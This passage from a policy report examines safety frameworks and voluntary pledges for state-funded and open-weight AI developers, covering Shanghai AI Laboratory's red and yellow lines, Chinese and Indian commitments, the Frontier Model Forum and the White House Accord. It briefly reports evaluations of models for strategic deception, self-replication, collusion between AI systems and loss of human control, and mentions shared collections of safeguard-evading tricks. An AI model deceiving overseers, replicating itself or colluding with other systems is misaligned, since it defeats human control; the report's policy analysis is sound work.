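The laboratory wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that later worked with Z.AI on open weights. The framework defines red lines, which are outcomes that a developer must not accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had set out this idea seven months earlier. The title refers to the 45° line on a graph along which safety improves as fast as capability. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while the developer of a model above it must provide much stronger assurance.

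*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) gives the framework's biological threshold as an example. A model crosses this red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework pairs the threshold with two existing benchmarks, one on hazardous knowledge and one on practical laboratory research. Under the framework, developers should predict a model's abilities before training, test them before release and continue to monitor the model afterwards.

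Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. It specifies red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical safety, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of human control. Like G42's thresholds, these stay fixed when the leading models improve.

### What the framework means for releasing weights

The two lines divide models into three zones. In the general framework, the middle zone depends on safeguards that an open developer lacks, such as checking users' identities, filtering what they type and overseeing where they run the model. Tse and colleagues identified this problem in their November 2026 framework, a companion to version 2.0, and proposed different rules for weights.

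| Zone | General framework | Companion for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights, provided that retrained and uncensored versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Release with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or host the model while assessing the weights |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

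To place a model in a zone, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what they could get out of it after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. The companion recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This is realistic, because the danger of a model with biological skills depends partly on whether companies that sell DNA check their orders. It also leaves enough discretion that two developers could apply the method honestly to the same model and reach opposite decisions, and a developer that wanted to publish could always cite some form of resilience to justify it.

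The laboratory did not co-author the companion, and there is no public sign that it has adopted the stricter rules for its own releases. Neither Zhao's report on the September models nor Yang's on Sage-Interaction mentions a zone, a threshold or a safety test.

### What the evaluations found

The laboratory published evaluations alongside the first version. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It assigned the results to the same three zones.

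No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, and only some reasoning models crossed it for deception and self-replication. Chen and colleagues put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion because the models were effective at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical risks, the team could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study before claiming anything further.

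These results would make the later companion awkward for open developers to follow literally. It calls for a staged or restricted release of any model in the yellow zone for persuasion, and by the 2025 results that would apply to most of the models in the study.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the evaluations in February under the same title. They added harder scenarios and tested ways of reducing the risks, but covered only five areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The omission of biological and chemical risks matters most, since the 2025 team had asked for deeper work on biology and the laboratory was building ever stronger scientific models. The laboratory may have tested Intern-S2 for biological misuse privately. If so, publishing a summary of the result would be the simplest way to show that it applies the framework to its own models.

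### The three Chinese signatories

Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul pledge: Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhang and colleagues found that none had published the safety framework it had promised. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which compares how developers classify risks, lists frameworks for five Western companies but none for Z.AI.

This is no longer quite right for Z.AI, which put its name to the open-weight framework of November 2026, two and a half years after Seoul. It is debatable whether that fulfils the pledge. The document covers thresholds, testing and decisions not to release, as the pledge requires, but it is written for open developers in general and consists mostly of recommendations. It takes its red lines from the laboratory's framework and does not commit Z.AI to apply them to any particular model. A strict reader would still want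 a short document in which the company promised to do so.

Z.AI's conduct is better evidence. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same skills could serve defenders and attackers. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then broadened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This kind of change in release practice is missing from TII, the South Korean contest and Shanghai AI Laboratory itself. However, the account comes from a document that Z.AI co-wrote, and it does not include the test results, say what would have stopped the release or attribute the change to the Seoul pledge.

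MiniMax has done less in public. Two of its staff are among the many contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which calls for dangerous-capability tests and thresholds before deployments whose consequences would be hard to reverse. The report does not represent any institution's position, so it does not bind MiniMax. METR's December 2025 list included no framework from MiniMax or 01.AI, and neither company is known to have published one since.

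Safety reporting is patchy among Chinese developers generally. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 had published results from risk evaluations. A September 2026 column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review cited a newer Concordia AI finding that five of ten leading developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year. The two counts cover different groups, so they are only weak evidence of improvement.

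### Why the laboratory wrote a framework

Chinese policy was moving in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new national emergency plan in February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The laboratory published its yellow lines three months later.

The laboratory is also close to the officials who write state guidance on AI safety. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee TC260. Its 2025 version covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out its call for a system of AI safety assessment. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, explained the framework in a commentary on the website of China's internet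 regulator.

However, none of this required the laboratory to publish anything. TC260's framework is not binding. The binding rules of 2023 make providers register public AI services and pass a security assessment, but the assessment mostly covers content, including whether answers uphold "core socialist values". The rules also fit a hosted chatbot better than a file of weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make frameworks for catastrophic risk mandatory, which implies that China had not already done so.

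Chinese companies also have a domestic pledge. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess models before making them public. A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing, and five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese developers therefore have a version of the Seoul pledge that their own authorities approve of, whether or not the Chinese government signs anything abroad.

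Scientific exchange explains the content of the framework better than policy does. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list of red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. *Towards AI-45° Law* presents the yellow line as an addition to policies such as Anthropic's, the first of which dates from 2023. Zhang and colleagues also cite an assessment that the laboratory's evaluations are converging with American and British ones. The summit may have helped indirectly by leading more companies to publish frameworks that the laboratory could read. But the main examples existed before the summit, and the laboratory could use them whether or not China signed.

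Reputation probably played a part too. Both versions of the framework came out in July, the month of Shanghai's World AI Conference, when foreign researchers and officials are in the city. A publication page for Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the 2025 evaluations, describes them as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". This motive explains why the laboratory published in English and with some fanfare. It explains the detailed thresholds less well, because a developer that only wanted good publicity could have stopped at general principles.

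Policy seems to explain the timing best and exchange the substance, though one laboratory is not enough to separate them. All three are weaker as reasons to hold back a model. The Chinese government has more direct means of restricting releases. It backs the laboratory and has been considering controls on model releases since at least June 2026, when officials began private talks about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open ones (Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*). The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that rules may eventually vary with a model's risk. So far Beijing has been permissive. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of several leading models that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, and Concordia AI's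 *AI Safety in China* summed up new export controls in October as "not the end of open weight".

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, after two years without direct talks on the subject (Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*). In July, Li (2026) expected the September talks to address open-source risks, along with frontier models and the theft of intellectual property (*US-China AI rivalry, part 1*).

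The public outcome was much more general. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Neither quoted passage mentions open weights, tests before release or Shanghai AI Laboratory. The negotiators may have discussed these in private, but they announced no commitments on them.

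*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both statements, which put the next exchange no later than November. The leaders' talks that month are not known to have produced any commitment on open models or on the laboratory.

If someone used a downloaded copy of Intern-S2 in an attack, American officials could contact Beijing through the incident channel, and Beijing could ask the laboratory what it knew about the model's abilities. That conversation would be more useful before the laboratory uploaded the model, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement for having it then.

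## Company forums and pledges that include state-funded developers

The American and Chinese governments have not announced any way to warn each other about a dangerous open model before its release. Six American companies can warn one another through their association, the Frontier Model Forum, but no state-funded developer belongs to it. In February 2026, two Indian developers with government backing, BharatGen and Sarvam, joined all six companies in making voluntary commitments at the AI summit in New Delhi, but those commitments do not deal with severe risks.

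### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, they had promised the White House that they would establish or join a body to develop shared safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, and the news list in its *Publications* shows no new member since.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers business associations. According to its *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and their representatives make up its operating board. It does not lobby, and it works mainly on the risks that matter most for open weights: advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

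In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes.

1. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a trick for getting around refusals.

2. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including details of who might be behind them.

3. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

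The agreement is voluntary. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of tricks for defeating safeguards, and that this information had helped them improve their models. It gave no examples of a company changing or delaying a release as a result.

A developer of open models would benefit most from the third kind, warnings about dangerous abilities. It cannot repair a vulnerability in copies that people have already downloaded, but a warning could reach it before it releases a model. If a Forum member discovered that a certain collection of biology papers gives a model a dangerous skill, it could tell the other five companies in confidence. The Apertus team in Switzerland, which might be about to publish a model trained on the same papers, would not hear about it through the Forum.

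### Whether a state-funded developer could join

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three conditions: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a commitment to take part in the Forum's work and fund it for at least three years. TII, the Apertus team and SK Telecom, which is still competing in South Korea's national model contest, would face different obstacles to joining.

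| Condition | TII | Apertus team | SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier ability | Doubtful, since recent Falcon models are small | Unlikely, since the team is not trying to compete at the frontier | Arguable; it has the resources, but its model trails the leaders |
| Public guidelines on severe risks | No safety framework known | Published work deals mainly with data and harmful answers | The contest does not require any |
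| A process that could delay a release | None made public | None made public | None made public |
| Three years of fees | Probably affordable | Hard to justify from a research budget | Affordable |
| Legal form | A state-owned company, which the conditions do not exclude | Two universities and a computing centre, while the conditions refer to "firms" | A private company, so no obstacle |

The Forum's definition of a frontier model is broader than the Seoul pledge's. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by a range of ordinary benchmarks or by tests of dangerous abilities. When TII released Falcon-H1R in January 2026, the models it had to outperform included OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Falcon-H1R did better than o1 on the 2024 mathematics competition but scored 61.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions,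 compared with about 75 per cent for o1. Given this mixed result, Falcon-H1R probably does not qualify.

A developer may not need a finished frontier model to join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum says that Amazon and Meta had to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" one when they applied. A South Korean company that won a place in the government's new frontier programme in 2027 could show this more easily than SK Telecom can now.

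The safety condition is harder to get around. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside evaluation. TII promised most of this when it signed the Seoul pledge, so preparing an application would mostly mean doing work it has already committed to.

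Among Abu Dhabi's other developers, G42 has published a framework, but its best-known open models are well behind the leaders. MBZUAI has a much stronger model, K2 Horizon, but no framework. The two have built models together before, and a joint laboratory that used G42's thresholds and MBZUAI's researchers would be a better candidate than either alone.

Publishing weights does not by itself rule out membership. Meta was already known for its open Llama models when it joined, and OpenAI published open models in 2025 while it was a member.

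State ownership could cause a problem that the conditions do not mention. Members exchange details of weaknesses in one another's products, and American companies might worry that a government-owned member would pass those details to its government's intelligence services. Members' representatives run the Forum, so they could presumably reject such an applicant. A university that publishes everything it does might find it just as hard to promise secrecy.

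### What outsiders can use

The Forum's public documents, which are free to read without joining, would help any of these developers write a safety framework. They include *Components of Safety Frameworks* (2024), *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and technical reports on testing capabilities, reducing risks and using outside assessors. A July 2026 brief covers tests for weapons and cyber risks in languages other than English, which is particularly relevant to developers working in Arabic, Korean or Hindi.

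Forum members share the more sensitive material only with each other, including guidance on how models should answer questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and related test data. The Forum hopes to publish more about this work but considers some of its tools too dangerous to release openly. It also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. MBZUAI would be the most sensible state-funded developer to include, because its K2 Horizon model is relatively capable and the model's published tests don't cover biological and chemical weapons.

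In a pilot like this, MBZUAI could receive a set of biology tests in confidence, run them on its next model after fine-tuning it to be harmful, and discuss the results with people who have done the same. MBZUAI would not have to sign anything about its releases, and the Forum could not stop the model's release if the results were bad.

### How India supports BharatGen and Sarvam

India's government supports model developers through the IndiaAI Mission. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reports that the mission received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 developers in two rounds. It selected Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI in the first round. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* lists the eight from the second round, including BharatGen and the large technology company Tech Mahindra.

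BharatGen is a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public university. The mission awarded it about 9.9 billion rupees (roughly $110 million), on top of earlier money from the science ministry. Sarvam, a private start-up in Bengaluru, received public support mainly through the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, with a subsidy of about 1 billion rupees. Like the companies in South Korea's contest, it counts as state-funded for the models it builds with that support.

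Sarvam and BharatGen both publish their models' weights. In 2025, Sarvam released a 24-billion-parameter model built on one from the French company Mistral. At the New Delhi summit it introduced two models of its own, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and put their weights online the following month. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, describes the larger one as capable of complex reasoning and of working in 22 Indian languages. BharatGen published Param-1, a small model for Hindi and English, in 2025, and followed it at the summit with the 17-billion-parameter Param2. The government also runs AIKosh, a national platform that offered 273 AI models and 7,541 datasets in February 2026.

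The Indian government chooses the developers and supplies their chips, so it has some of the same leverage as South Korea's government. In early 2026 it was planning to buy 20,000 more chips. It could make the next allocation depend on a test for severe risks.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces two commitments and then reads out four, the last three nearly the same. Other accounts agree that there were two.

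Under the first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", the companies will publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is about evaluating models in more languages and cultural settings, especially those of developing countries.

The Asia Group lists 11 signatories to the pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket. The minister called 12 people to the stage by their first names, so the list may be missing one. The list includes all six members of the Frontier Model Forum and four of the 12 developers that the IndiaAI Mission supports, which makes this the pledge with the most state-funded signatories so far.

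Neither commitment concerns severe risks. The companies did not promise to test whether their models could help with weapons, set thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that these subjects were missing from the official outcome. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, called the existence of any commitments "a good sign".

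The second commitment could still improve safety. A company that took it seriously might find that its safeguards are weaker in Tamil or Bengali, as the safety institutes' joint tests would suggest, and fix them. This would help more with a hosted chatbot than with an open model, because people can remove an open model's safeguards in any language.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and tests translated from English can miss what local people would ask. A health test written in the West, for example, may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India. They recommend independent evaluations and regular publication of the results, but the commitments guarantee neither.

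### What the signatories have done since

The companies have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, to publish their usage data, so none has missed the deadline. They are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, run for the G7 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that organisations can submit reports at any time and that the OECD publishes them. This gives outsiders a place to check the companies' progress, which the Seoul pledge did not provide.

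Some of the companies were already doing what they promised. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. New reports from either would fulfil the first commitment without showing that it had changed anything. BharatGen and Sarvam would be better tests, since they had no comparable series of reports. But both can report only on the services they host, not on downloaded copies of their models.

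The Frontier Model Forum's brief on multilingual tests is the most interesting development on the second commitment. It came out less than five months after the summit and applied multilingual testing to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the commitments had left out. The Forum may have planned the brief regardless of the summit. But if the New Delhi signatories adopted those tests, their pledge about languages would cover some severe risks, and the Indian developers would have a reason to run the tests.

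### The declaration that governments endorsed

Governments adopted a separate text at the summit, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations supporting it, and more joined in the following days. Its supporters included the United States and China, although the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

Governments could easily accept the declaration because it is not binding and contains little they might object to. It promotes wider access to AI, training for workers and the use of AI in science and health care. The part that comes closest to addressing safety is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. A small national laboratory could find the collection useful, but no developer has to use it before publishing a model.

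India had endorsed stronger language at Seoul, where it joined the ministers' statement recognising a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations. In 2026, when it hosted a summit and had developers of its own, it did not include that role in either main text. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same change across the series of summits, from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its practical effects in New Delhi.

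India, as host, was only partly responsible for the declaration's lack of firm rules on testing. The White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so a declaration with such rules would probably have lost American support. A company pledge did not need the agreement of 88 governments and organisations, so the Indian government could have asked its four developers to promise to run a severe-risk test even if no other country had wanted one.

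### Governments as organisers of company pledges

The two routes to a developer are less separate than they seem, because governments organised all the main international and American company pledges.

| Pledge | Organiser | State-funded signatories | Are severe risks covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | United States | None | Yes |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | TII, and G42 as a borderline case | Yes |
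| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | India | BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | United States | None | Yes |

A host government can usually persuade its own companies to sign a pledge. Naver and Samsung signed at Seoul, and the four Indian developers signed in New Delhi. The Geneva summit is therefore an opportunity to reach ETH Zurich and EPFL, the universities that develop Apertus, because the Swiss government will host it and funds most of their work. The government could invite them to sign a pledge on severe risks without interfering with academic freedom, since they could decline.

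The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how much the choice of guests matters. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

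1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

These terms are more concrete than the New Delhi commitments. TII could copy most of them, although its parent council would have to find a genuinely independent committee. But all six signatories are American, and the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu's (2026) summary of the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* includes an instruction to "police yourselves".

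Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will eventually become law. If the standards prove good, the US government could ask the UAE or South Korea to apply them to their own developers. Leading American companies would already have accepted the same standards, which would remove one of the main objections to a clause on model release in the Emirati technology deal.

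Nvidia could spread the same practices abroad without diplomacy. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models* lists Sarvam among eight companies that will build open models with Nvidia, sharing research, data and computing power. The coalition's purpose is to build models, not to make them safe. But if it produces a frontier model, Nvidia will be committed to monitoring that model and having an outsider check the controls, and Sarvam's staff could take part in the tests.

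Companies may also try to organise themselves. Stan (2026) reported a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The industry runs FINRA, but its power comes from the government, because American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it and a regulator supervises it. It can fine members or expel them from the business. Without such a law, an AI body could end a company's membership but couldn't stop it from doing business, and a developer in Abu Dhabi or Zurich would have even less to fear from it.

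### How well companies keep their promises

The most detailed study of a comparable pledge looked at the White House commitments of 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed first, and sixteen had signed by July 2024. They made eight promises, such as testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, reporting on models' abilities and sharing information about risks.

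In August 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a detailed scoring guide to grade 16 companies on the eight promises, based on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

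A company that scored zero may still have had excellent security for its weights and kept quiet about it, which would be a sensible precaution against thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores rely on disclosure and treat this as part of the problem, since outsiders have no other way of checking. They recommend that future pledges state more precisely what companies must do and require them to publish evidence that others can verify.

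The Seoul pledge has a similarly mixed record. Most signatories published a safety framework, but several did not, and the highest score SaferAI gave any framework was 34 per cent. The two studies measured different things, so they do not show that companies got worse between 2023 and 2024.

### Whether this applies to state-funded developers

The American results could be too optimistic for state-funded developers. OpenAI and Google have large safety teams, constant press attention and customers who ask about security. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers with public promises they do not keep. Public laboratories abroad have fewer of these resources and pressures. TII missed the Seoul deadline and does not appear to have lost a customer, a grant or a partner over it.

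A state-funded developer might score better in other respects. The study rewarded disclosure, and projects such as Apertus and K2 Horizon publish far more about their data and training than most companies do. Companies were weakest at protecting weights, which matters for an open developer only until release. But a high score for openness would be weak evidence of whether the developer would hold back a dangerous model, and several of the eight promises are unrelated to that decision.

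Governments that fund AI developers can also use that funding to enforce pledges. If OpenAI ignores a voluntary commitment, the White House can complain, but it does not set OpenAI's budget. India's government organised the New Delhi commitments and supports four of the signatories, so it could require the promised reports before giving them more chips. Abu Dhabi's Executive Council could do the same with TII's overdue framework. Neither government has announced such a step, so for now the pledges depend on goodwill, as they did in the United States, where companies' average score was 53 per cent.
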